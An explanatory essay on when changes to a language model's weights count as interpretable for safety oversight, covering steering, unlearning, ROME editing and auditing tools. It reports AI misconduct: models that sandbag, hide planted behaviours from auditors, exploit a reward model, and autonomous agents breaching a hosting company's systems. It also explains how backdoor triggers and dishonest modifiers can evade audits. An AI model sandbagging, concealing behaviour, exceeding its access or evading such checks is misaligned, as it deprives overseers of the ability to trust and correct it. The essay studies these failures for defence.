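# What makes a change to an AI model's weights interpretable for safety assurance

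## Changing a trained model, and what an overseer needs to know about the change

A large language model is a program that uses billions of stored numbers to predict how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Training automatically adjusts these numbers until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Developers often change the numbers again after training, perhaps to correct a fact, make the model's tone less flattering, or remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They often call such a change "interpretable", a word that matters most to people who did not make the change but have to decide whether the changed model is safe to use. The word can mean at least four different things.

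### Inside the model

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Its stored numbers are mostly weights, and the rest are biases. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual description, in which a weight sets the strength and sign of the connection between two neurons, and a bias shifts the threshold at which a neuron becomes active. People tend to call both "weights". These numbers stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers that the network computes for one input and then discards.

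Most of the computation repeats one simple step. Part of a layer takes a list of activations h, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of biases b:

output = Wh + b

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, then passes that list through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the running list as a shared channel, called the residual stream. Each component adds its output to the stream, so the final list is the sum of the starting list and every component's output.

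Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" from the current token and "keys" from the earlier ones, and where query and key match well it copies over more of the earlier token's content. That is how "bank" comes to mean the side of a river in a sentence that has already mentioned mud and fish. The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), works on one token at a time:

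MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ maps the list onto a much larger number of neurons, the function σ suppresses their weak signals, and W₂ returns the result to the original length.

Barez and colleagues associate MLP blocks with the recall of facts, among other things. In an idealised case, one neuron becomes active whenever the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, and a single large weight in W₂, leading from that neuron to an output that stands for "in San Francisco", would be enough to store the bridge's location. Real networks are seldom this simple. They represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, and one neuron may take part in dozens of unrelated concepts, so nobody can simply look up which weights hold a given fact.

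### What fine-tuning and adapters do to the weights

A weight modification, or edit, is any change to the stored numbers of a trained model, whatever the method. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The weight difference is the modified model's weights minus the original model's, written ΔW for a single matrix.

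Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so many developers use a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. They leave W unchanged and train two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the weight difference, ΔW = BA. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. A reduces the 4,096 incoming activations to eight numbers, and B turns these into an addition to the output. Whatever the input, the addition is a mixture of the same eight directions. With rank 1 there is only one direction, and the input determines only how much of it the layer adds.

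An adapter's file is small, but merging it into the model usually changes nearly all 16.8 million numbers in the matrix, because the product BA has hardly any zeros. Low rank limits only the number of independent directions the change can take.

Terms for changing a trained model are used loosely. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) classify 48 techniques for adapting an existing model. They point out that "fine-tuning" can mean updating all the parameters, training with some layers frozen, or training an adapter. Someone told only that a model was fine-tuned therefore learns very little about ΔW.

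### Editing, steering and unlearning

Model editing means changing weights to alter a specific fact or behaviour without general retraining. For example, if a country elects a new prime minister and the model still names the old one, a developer can adjust the weights so that it gives the new name, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. Some methods calculate the adjustment to a single MLP matrix directly from an equation, without a training run.

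Steering means pushing the model along a direction tied to a behaviour. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer picks a concept, computes a vector for it (for instance, the difference between the activations on contrasting prompts) and adds that vector to the activations at chosen layers while the model generates text. A firm whose assistant gushes over every customer's idea could compute the direction that separates gushing replies from plain ones and subtract some of it. Anthropic once let the public chat with a version of its model Claude in which it had amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, and that version described its own physical form as the bridge.

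Steering of this kind happens at run time and doesn't change the stored weights. The developer can restore the original model by switching the steering off, which is why Ostermann and colleagues count reversibility among its advantages. A permanent weight change is saved in the model file and is copied whenever the file is copied.

The gap between the two is narrower than it looks, though. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put fine-tuning, adapters and steering into one formula. If v is the steering vector and m its strength, then

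Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv)

The left side is the original layer with steering added at runtime, and the right side is a layer with a different bias and no steering. A developer who always adds the same vector at the same place can therefore store it in the model permanently by replacing b with b + mv (or by adding a bias, if the architecture has none there), which is an ordinary weight modification.

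The equivalence depends on the vector being constant. If the developer applies it only to certain prompts or recomputes it for each input, no single bias can replace it. A constant bias also can't exactly reproduce a weight difference, which adds ΔW·h to the output, an amount that varies with the input. *First-Order Steering* (2026) therefore treats a steering vector as an approximation to a weight update and derives bounds on the error. An overseer who compares two weight files will find steering that a developer has stored as a bias but miss the same steering applied at run time.

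Unlearning means changing a model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge or abilities. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) deals with a routine case, a coding model that learned programming interfaces that are now outdated. The more serious case is hazardous knowledge learned from web text. *ConceptGuard* (2026) uses the standard setup of a forget set (examples whose influence should be removed) and a retain set (examples on which performance should stay the same).

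*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "unlearning", defines it more strictly, as a result approximately equivalent to retraining the model without the forget set. Under this definition, unlearning must also remove any useful skill that came from the forget set. A method designed to keep that skill may be valuable, but it counts as suppression or editing. A person who wants their data out of a model has reason to insist on the strict definition, while a developer worried about weapons mostly wants to remove an ability and leave the rest of the model intact.

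### Who decides, and on what evidence

Safety assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a system's risks are low enough. It developed in fields such as nuclear power and aerospace, and one of its main tools is the safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. For a modified model, this involves a claim, evidence for it, and a person who has to decide whether to accept it. The claim might be that, when customers use the model through the company's own chat service, it no longer gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent and has otherwise kept its abilities. Test results, a comparison of weights and a record of the training could all be evidence. The condition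 about the chat service matters because the claim would need quite different evidence if strangers could download the model and train it further.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a well-formed safety case may exist without anyone understanding it, because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write their documents. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it.

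An edit also calls existing safety assurance into question, because the earlier tests were run on the original model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audit findings should lapse automatically once a key assumption behind them no longer holds. The overseer is whoever must then judge whether the modified model may be used: an internal safety team, an outside auditor or a regulator.

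What an overseer can find out depends first on access. Writers on auditing usually distinguish white-box, grey-box and black-box access, but they define these terms differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), white-box access includes the training data, and grey-box access means logs and system prompts without the model's internals. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) puts data and documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box". In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), access ranges from a model's outputs to the activations of all its layers. Because the definitions vary, it is safer to describe overseers by what they have access to than by these labels.

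An overseer with access to the weights and training records, typically the developer's own safety team, can compute the change ΔW in every weight matrix, look up which examples produced the change, and repeat the procedure to check whether it gives the same result.

An overseer who has only the changed model's weights might be an auditor who has received the model file, or anyone who downloads an openly published model. This overseer can inspect activations, run any test and try further training. But computing ΔW also requires the original model's weights, and even with both sets of weights, the overseer has no record of how the original was changed.

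An overseer with query-only access can send inputs and see outputs, but nothing else. The typical example in *AI Forensics* is an external regulator or incident-response team that arrives after something has gone wrong. Such an overseer cannot directly confirm which weights changed, or whether any did.

In practice, access can be even more limited. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted the only external investigation, spending six days in OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved.

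The modifier, the person or company that makes the change, may be mistaken or dishonest, and the difference matters to the overseer. A mistaken engineer might sincerely believe that an edit affects only one fact. Brundage and colleagues also distinguish unintentional errors from intentional deception, and they expect less intensive audits to catch errors more readily than fraud. In the threat model of *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey on verifying unlearning, a dishonest provider controls the whole training process, so it can alter the logs or train the final model specifically to pass the verifier's checks. Goyal and colleagues consider a simpler trick, in which the developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to some other input.

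This complicates the ranking of overseers by access. Training records are the richest evidence about a modifier's work when the modifier is honest but mistaken. A dishonest modifier may have written them to mislead the overseer, so they are little better than the modifier's word unless the overseer can check them against something the modifier does not control.

### Four criteria, and a case that splits them

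Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that interpretability research should be explicit about its audience and the decisions it is meant to support. Applied to weight changes, that advice pulls apart four claims which the single word "interpretable" runs together:

- A change is explainable in words if the modifier can give a rationale, a statement of what the change does and why it should work.
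- A change is confined if the modifier can identify which weights or components carry the fact or behaviour and keep the change within them.
- A change has predictable side effects if the modifier can say beforehand which behaviours, other than the intended one, will alter and by how much.
- A change is auditable if someone other than the modifier can check a stated claim about it.

Suppose a railway company's assistant tells passengers where to collect lost property, and the lost property office moves from Mill Street to the harbour. An engineer finds the MLP matrix that seems to supply the address, changes only that matrix, and writes a clear explanation of what she did and why. The change is explainable and, as far as she can tell, confined. A week later, staff discover that the assistant also sends people to the harbour for ticket refunds, though the refund desk is still on Mill Street.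 The engineer did not foresee this, and no one else could have predicted it from her explanation.

Whether the change can be audited depends on who is checking and what they want to check. An auditor with both model files can confirm within minutes that no other matrix differs. A consumer regulator with access only to the chat window cannot confirm this, but it could discover the error about refunds if it thought to ask about them.

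If the engineer had instead fine-tuned the whole model on two thousand corrected conversations, her explanation would have been just as easy to follow, but the change would have spread through every layer. She could also have dishonestly used the same matrix to make the assistant recommend the company's own travel insurance as well, and left that out of her paragraph. The auditor's comparison of the two files would not have revealed this, because it would still have shown one changed matrix, as she had said.

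## The view that the change must be explainable in words

An overseer who approves a modified model is approving a claim about it. A matrix of 16.8 million numbers is neither true nor false, so nobody can dispute it. But the claim that the railway engineer's edit changed only the lost property address could be refuted by asking the model one question about ticket refunds and finding that its answer had changed. The best reason to demand a rationale is that once the modifier has put a claim into words, other people can question it, work out what else would have to be true, and check.

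Requiring an explanation in words also suits overseers with different levels of access to the model. A regulator who can only query the model cannot use ΔW, but she can test a written explanation of the change against the model's responses. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show they understand a safety case, which is possible only if there is a statement to understand.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing a modified model can't replace explaining the change, because tests show which behaviour shifted and when, but not why. Without knowing why, testers can't anticipate the next shift, and a model that passes an audit may still fail after a minor update. This seems right, although an explanation helps only if it is true.

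*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) turns the demand for an explanation in words into a task that researchers can score. A method receives the original model, the modified model and a plain-language question about how they differ, and must answer the question correctly. Interpretability research often has no known correct answers to check against, but here researchers can create them by deciding what a change should do, training it into a model, and testing whether a method recovers the description they started from.

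How much an overseer should trust a rationale depends on where it came from. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton distinguished transparency, where a person understands how a model or its training procedure works, from post-hoc explanation, which describes a finished model without necessarily revealing how it works. Lipton was writing about whole models, but the distinction also applies to changes. A modifier who builds a change by a simple procedure can name it after the procedure, which is a limited kind of transparency. A description extracted from the finished change is post-hoc. The comparative explanations that Ciaperoni and colleagues propose are also post-hoc, but they come with experiments on both models that could prove them wrong.

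### Naming a change after the way it was made

Weight arithmetic builds the rationale into the procedure. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, researchers take one model and train two copies of it to behave in opposite ways. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, they instruct the model to be sycophantic, collect its answers to simple questions, and fine-tune a copy on those answers with the instruction removed. They then do the same with the opposite instruction. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₊ and θ₋ for the weights of the two copies, the sycophancy direction is

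w = (θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋

A developer who wants a less sycophantic model subtracts some multiple of w from its weights.

The subtraction should cancel whatever both copies learned, such as the general style of the training answers. An idealised sum makes it clear what remains. Suppose each copy's weight difference consists of a shared part c, a part s that carries the trait (with opposite signs in the two copies), and an incidental part, a in one copy and b in the other:

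θ₊ − θ₀ = c + s + a

θ₋ − θ₀ = c − s + b

w = 2s + (a − b)

The shared part c is gone, but a − b remains. If the sycophantic answers were also longer than the others, w also encodes length, and the developer labels all of it "sycophancy". The name accurately describes the contrast the developer set up, but it leaves out anything else that differed between the two sets of answers, which the developer may not know about.

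The names are still useful, because the directions often work on inputs unlike their training data. On sycophancy tests that differed from the training data, weight steering outperformed activation steering, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics with no refusals in the training, then added a refusal direction built from a few blatantly harmful requests. Weight steering restored refusals to harmful questions disguised as school mathematics problems, while activation steering with the same refusal data did not. The evidence on side effects is much weaker, because the researchers checked for them only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

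They also use named directions to interpret weight changes made by other people. They compute the cosine similarity between a weight difference of unknown origin and an "evil" direction. The similarity is close to 1 when the two point the same way. Apart from "a few weird cases", the score identified the models whose training data is known to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. The researchers didn't need to find an input on which the model misbehaved. They doubt that a single, possibly unreliable evilness score is of much practical use, and warn that a direction built from recognisable misbehaviour may miss kinds that people can't recognise.

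### Training a model to describe its own change

The overseer often can't rely on the training recipe, because the modifier keeps the training data private or there is too much of it to read. Goel and colleagues address this with Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a single low-rank adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes the model output a description of its fine-tuning.

Training the adapter takes thousands of weight changes with known descriptions, so they manufactured them, starting from the description. For the topic of basketball, they had a language model write replies in the persona of a fan and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. They also hid the behaviour behind a trigger. The copy brought up the NBA only when the user's message opened with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise it answered like any assistant. They did this for 4,760 topics, each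 with a random three-digit code, and stored every change as a rank-1 adapter. Then they trained the describing adapter A, of rank 16, on 4,660 of the changes by minimising

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢₜ | qᵢ, earlier tokens of yᵢ)

Here P is the probability under the i-th modified model with A added, qᵢ is the question ("What topic were you trained on?") and yᵢₜ is the t-th token of the correct answer. The loss is small when every modified model, with the same A added, gives high probability to its own topic. If a model was not used to train A, A cannot have memorised its topic, so a correct answer has to come from that model's own weights.

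Goel and colleagues tested the adapter on 100 held-back changes, using an automated judge to score its answers from 1 to 5. The answers averaged 4.76 and 4.82 on two models of about four billion parameters. For comparison, they also put twenty ordinary questions to each modified model and asked a stronger model to guess the topic from the replies. This method scored 1.38 on the first of the two models. The adapter scored 4.66 on a kind of trigger absent from its training, an invisible character at the start of the message.

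The topic adapter failed on a different kind of change. For a second task, the team fine-tuned 8,860 copies, each on 100 news stories based on a single headline, and trained another adapter to recover the headline. That adapter scored 4.22 and 4.56 on its own task. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 and 1.08 on the news changes, and the news adapter scored only 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic changes, about the same as the modified models score with no adapter.

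The method also failed to find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to output the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five models they tried. They suggest tentatively that finding the trigger may be inherently harder than finding the topic. For example, a short program can compare a scrambled version of its input with a stored value and print "yes" if they match. The code shows that the program may print "yes", but finding the input that makes it do so can be practically impossible. An overseer using this method would learn that the model has a hidden behavior involving basketball, but not what triggers it.

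The answers also come from the modified model with the adapter attached, while the overseer has to approve the model without it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter could interfere with the change it is meant to describe.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to fix the poor transfer. They moved to a 70-billion-parameter model and made nearly 700 modified versions of it in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play and odd habits such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They trained the adapters behind their main results on six or seven of these categories. They also added a stage that trains the adapter to prefer the more accurate of two descriptions, to discourage it from inventing behaviours.

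Their main test was *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which was built for comparing auditing tools. It has 56 modified models, each with one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to reveal its behaviour when questioned. An AI agent investigates each model with the tool it is given, then makes ten guesses about the behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess matches the real one.

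An agent with an introspection adapter succeeded in 59 per cent of audits, while Shenoy and colleagues report 53 per cent for the next-best tool. The lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for a tool that needs no access to the weights and uses an auxiliary model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits with ordinary chat alone. The scoring is also generous for oversight, since an audit with one correct guess and nine false ones counts as a success.

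AuditBench also shows that a good description needs a competent reader. Several tools produced accurate evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them on their own, but these tools gave the agent little or no help. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, couldn't tell signal from noise, or had the evidence but formed no hypothesis from it.

Shenoy and colleagues' other tests show more clearly what these descriptions leave out. One used a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The trained model had 52 habits, all serving that aim. Over 100 questions, its answers revealed 16 of the habits with the adapter and two without it. None of the answers mentioned the aim. Sixteen is rather impressive, because Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to describe one behaviour per model. But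 an overseer who corrected those 16 habits would leave the other 36, and the aim behind them, in the model.

In another test, nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. A summary of the adapter's answers identified the loss of refusals 57.8 per cent of the time, and at least once for seven of the nine models, but it did not mention the cipher. As with the triggers, the description left out the condition under which the behaviour occurs.

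The hardest case involved two models that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter attached, 33.0 per cent of their answers described some kind of sandbagging, although not the specific kind, compared with 15.8 per cent of answers from AuditBench models that do not sandbag. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that when a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, its answers still tend to attribute some of them to it, and that these false positives are worst on the unmodified original model.

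Two follow-ups have tested the limits of the approach. The models so far all had behaviours that were deliberately trained into them. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied unintended changes. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned adapters from Hugging Face, most of them made for unrelated purposes, and measured how each had changed the original model's tendency to comply with 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. They then trained introspection adapters to output whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. Their own design processes the original layer's output separately from the fine-tuning's contribution to it, which earlier adapters could not access directly.

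On models and categories that were both new, Yoshida and colleagues' adapter got the direction right only 56.3 per cent of the time for one family of models and 51.9 per cent for the other. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48.4 and 51.0 per cent. The standard introspection adapter did worse than this baseline in both families. Results were better on new models in familiar categories, with 72.6 per cent against 64.6 for the baseline in the first family. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal states was often about as good, although it doesn't produce a paragraph a person can read, as the adapter does. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that classification alone gives no clear reason to prefer introspection.

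The other follow-up, from November 2026, deals with the shortage of training examples. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that the usual training quickly leads to memorisation of the few hundred modified models it uses. They make more examples by averaging the weights of two existing models and pairing the result with a merged description. The averaged model tends to have something of both behaviours. On AuditBench, this raised the share of answers that identified the hidden behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain they put at 31 per cent, which implies a rise from about 15 to about 20 per cent. The gain was 0.36 points on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and then gone through the tougher of the two concealment trainings. Averaging cannot produce a behaviour that none of the original models had, and Boëlle and colleagues expect changes made by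 reinforcement learning to remain difficult.

Laboratory tests may also overstate how well all these methods work. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. The difference alone often revealed the subject of the training. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, it translated into words like "culinary". An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to training data that all concerns one subject, and mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them.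 Shenoy and colleagues took precautions of this kind for some of their training models, but a commercial fine-tune on a large mixed dataset is still likely to be harder to describe than a model with one planted quirk.

### Explaining the shift itself

An adapter's description arrives without any evidence for itself. Ciaperoni and colleagues start from the other end, with a measured change in behaviour, and ask what an explanation of it would have to establish. Let B be a score for the behaviour, such as the percentage of urgent cases in which a model tells the user to seek immediate help. A shift has occurred when

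|B(modified) − B(original)| > ε

where ε is a threshold that someone fixes in advance for the application. A good explanation then has to meet ten requirements as far as possible:

| Requirement | What the explanation must do |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | Examine both models with the same prompts, probes and settings |
| Localization | Point to the layers or components where the relevant difference lies |
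| Contrastive relevance | Pick out differences that go with the shift, and discount those that appear even when behaviour stays the same |
| Robustness | Hold up when someone rewords the prompts or repeats the training |
| Specificity | Separate the effect of this change from the drift that any further training causes |
| Causal verifiability | Yield a hypothesis that an experiment on the model could refute |
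| Operability | Identify something a developer can adjust without much other damage |
| Onset | Show when in the sequence of versions the explanatory factor first appeared |
| Traceability | Tie each claim to the data, prompts and settings behind it |
| Clarity and calibration | Make sense to its audience, and keep correlations apart from tested causes |

Specificity and causal verifiability are the most important criteria for distinguishing a verbal explanation of the change from a well-written story. To test specificity, the researchers make a placebo, which is a second model modified by the same procedure with different data. If the placebo shifts in the same way, the suspected training data doesn't explain the shift. To test causation, they swap part of one model's computation into the other and check whether the behaviour transfers too.

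The worked example is a model of half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on bad medical advice that plays down symptoms and discourages prompt action. On 93 prompts describing urgent situations, the original model recommended immediate care 29.0 per cent of the time and the modified model 10.8 per cent. The placebo, a model with the same kind of adapter but trained on correct medical advice, did so 36.6 per cent of the time, a rise too small to be statistically significant. The drop therefore came from the bad advice and not from further training on medical text in general.

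Next they compared the two models' internal representations, which differed most at layer 22 of 24. This is only a correlation, so they tested it by activation patching. While the modified model wrote its answer, they replaced its layer 22 activations with the original model's at each step. The urgent-care rate rose to 22.6 per cent, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. Doing the same at layer 3 gave 7.5 per cent, which is no recovery. When they put the modified model's layer 22 activations into the original model, the original's rate fell from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent.

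Comparing the modified model with the original also corrected an explanation that had seemed sound when the modified model was examined alone. For one prompt about a mild headache, a standard method for tracing an answer to words in the prompt singled out "headache" in the modified model. But "mild" was the word whose influence had grown most relative to the original. That fits the training data, where Ciaperoni and colleagues found examples that described symptoms such as chest pressure spreading to the jaw, followed by advice to relax and wait.

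A transition report collects these findings in a structured record that identifies the two models, states the shift and its confidence interval, and marks each finding as correlational or causal. It also has a section for open items. Here, that section lists the onset of the shift, which is unknown because nobody examined intermediate versions. Such a report could help meet legal duties to document changes, though it is not presented as proof of compliance.

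This is a much better rationale than a bare paragraph, but producing it required some judgment calls. On three larger models, the same measure of difference pointed to the last layer, where patching is meaningless because it reproduces the original's output. Ciaperoni and colleagues switched to another version of the measure, which gave a usable layer for one model. For another, patching at the top-ranked layer produced broken text, so they used the second-ranked layer. For the largest, the new measure also pointed to the last layer, and they used the third-to-last to match the small model. Patching moved the answers towards the original's in every case, so the results are still informative, but an overseer would want to know how many layers the modifier tried.

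The larger limitation is that the method explains a shift only after someone has decided what to measure. The report on the medical model covers urgent-care recommendations thoroughly, but it would be the same even if the training had also caused the model to make more mistakes with drug doses.

### What a wrong description costs

Ciaperoni and colleagues give an example of how easily a false explanation can be accepted. Treating an eight-billion-parameter model as a black box, they added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each urgent prompt. The original model then recommended urgent care significantly more often, while the model with the bad medical training and a placebo fine-tuned on creative writing both hardly reacted. The placebo result leaves no support for the explanation that the medical training taught the model to ignore signs of seriousness, though the confidence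 intervals are too wide to prove that the two fine-tuned models are alike on this point. Without the placebo, a modifier could have given that explanation in good faith, and an overseer who accepted it might have asked for different medical data and expected that to fix the problem.

An overseer can at least catch a false statement of this kind, because it makes a prediction that can be tested. An omission is worse, because the advantage of words is that they can be refuted, and an omission gives the overseer nothing to refute. Everything the railway engineer wrote could be true and pass every test a reader would think to draw from it, yet mention neither refunds nor travel insurance.

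How accurate must a description be before it is useful? That depends on how common the fault is and what the overseer does with the answer. If a share p of models has some fault, and a method reports it in a share d of the faulty models and a share f of the sound ones, then the share of its reports that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer set questions about another network by reading its raw weights, without running that network or seeing an earlier version of it. They trained it only on harmless oddities such as dead neurons, and it then detected 94 per cent of backdoors of one standard type, with a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. The networks it read had only about 2,000 parameters each. Such a reader must also handle the many ways of writing down the same network, since even one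 low-rank adapter has infinitely many factorizations (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026, *W2T*).

Suppose that one model in a hundred has a backdoor. Among 1,000 models, the method would flag about nine of the ten bad ones and 198 of the 990 good ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 20 per cent to just under 1 per cent. Kabra and colleagues agree that the present rate is too high for deployment. On the same assumptions, a model that the method does not flag has a less than 0.1 per cent chance of having a backdoor, down from 1 per cent before the test. The method is therefore good enough for deciding which models to inspect first, but not for rejecting a model. This lower risk also applies only to that type of backdoor. When the attack took a route through the network that leaves a weaker mark on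 the weights, the method was much less able to tell good models from bad.

The sandbagging figures for introspection adapters are weaker. A single answer describing sandbagging is about twice as likely from a model that sandbags as from one that doesn't, so it would raise an overseer's estimate of the chance of sandbagging from, say, one in twenty to one in ten. Asking the same model a hundred times doesn't multiply the evidence, because a model that doesn't sandbag but is prone to such answers will keep giving them. The overseer needs to know how much the rate of these answers varies among models that don't sandbag, and how it compares across many that do, but Shenoy and colleagues had only two sandbagging models.

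A decision to clear a model should therefore rest on the miss rate, measured on changes that nobody designed for the test. Yoshida and colleagues' collection of downloaded adapters is the closest example so far, and on new models and new categories their method does barely better than making the same guess every time.

All these error rates also depend on the modifier not working against the method. The AuditBench models learned to withhold their behaviour from a questioner, but they weren't trained against an introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, so a dishonest modifier could keep training a model until the adapter gave a harmless description. Lipton warned in 2016 that optimising explanations to satisfy an audience may produce ones that are plausible but misleading. Boëlle and colleagues mention that whoever certifies models could keep the adapter private.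 That would make it harder to train against, but the developer and the public would have to take the certifier's description on trust.

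## The view that the change must be confined to a known part of the network

Comparing two weight files shows every weight that changed, including any that a written rationale leaves out. In the railway case, an auditor can establish that only one matrix differs without relying on the engineer's honesty or her understanding of her own work, as long as both files are genuine.

The case for confining a change starts from the fact that if only one matrix differs, the overseer knows where to look. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, argue that targeted audits and regression tests (old tests repeated after a change) take little effort when an edit has an explicit scope.

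A confined change can also damage less of the model's behaviour. This is the strongest argument for the view because it applies even to behaviour that nobody tested. Testers can try only some prompts, but if a component plays no part in arithmetic, changing it can't damage arithmetic on any prompt. For the argument to hold, the part must be small and the overseer must know what it does, not just where it is. Even then, the layers after the edited one keep their weights but receive different inputs, so they may compute something different.

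Reversibility is a weaker argument for confining a change than it first appears, because anyone who kept the original file can undo any change, however large. A small edit adds the option of subtracting it later while leaving other edits in place. It may also leave a recognisable mark. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the simple structure of one common kind of edit to identify the edited layer.

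### Few weights, few directions or few behaviours

People call a change "local" when it alters few weights, few directions (low rank), or few behaviours. An overseer mostly cares about behaviours, but weights and directions are much easier to count.

A change can alter many weights but few directions in a matrix's output, or few weights but many directions, and neither count gives the number of behaviours that will change. A merged rank-1 adapter usually alters nearly every weight in a matrix but moves the output in only one direction. Doubling the 4,096 weights on the diagonal of a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs alters only 0.02 per cent of the weights but allows the output to move in any of 4,096 directions. Changing a single weight leading from a neuron that responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge might affect one fact, while changing one from a neuron that is active on all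 text could affect every answer.

### The smallest edit that changes one fact

Much of today's model editing descends from Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, along with a method for finding where a model stores a fact. They gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Finally, they reran the noisy prompts while restoring some of the activations to their original values. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. The effect peaked in the middle layers, so they chose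 to edit an MLP matrix there, though these results don't establish whether that is the best place to edit.

ROME treats that matrix W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the list of neuron activations when the model has just processed "Space Needle", and the value Wk is what the matrix adds to the residual stream, where later layers can use it. To make the model answer "Paris", the modifier needs a new value v and a change that satisfies

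(W + ΔW)k = v

Let r = v − Wk be the gap between the new value and the old one. Each row of ΔW, multiplied by k, must give the matching entry of r. Many rows would do. The smallest one points along k, because any part at right angles to k adds to the row's size and contributes nothing to the product. Stacking these rows gives the smallest possible change:

ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

This is a rank-1 change, and its effect on any other key x at this layer is easy to work out:

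ΔW·x = (v − Wk) × (kᵀx) / (kᵀk)

The output for x changes in proportion to how much x overlaps with k. This is one possible cause of the railway company's refund error. If the model's key for the refund desk overlapped heavily with its key for the lost property office, an edit that moved one to the harbour would also have moved the other.

ROME refines the formula, because some keys are much more common in real text than others. Meng and colleagues collected keys from a sample of Wikipedia text as the columns of a matrix K, computed C = KKᵀ, and used

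ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The factor C⁻¹ shrinks the edit in directions where other keys are large, so the outputs for common keys change less. If the keys are spread evenly in all directions, the formula reduces to the simpler one.

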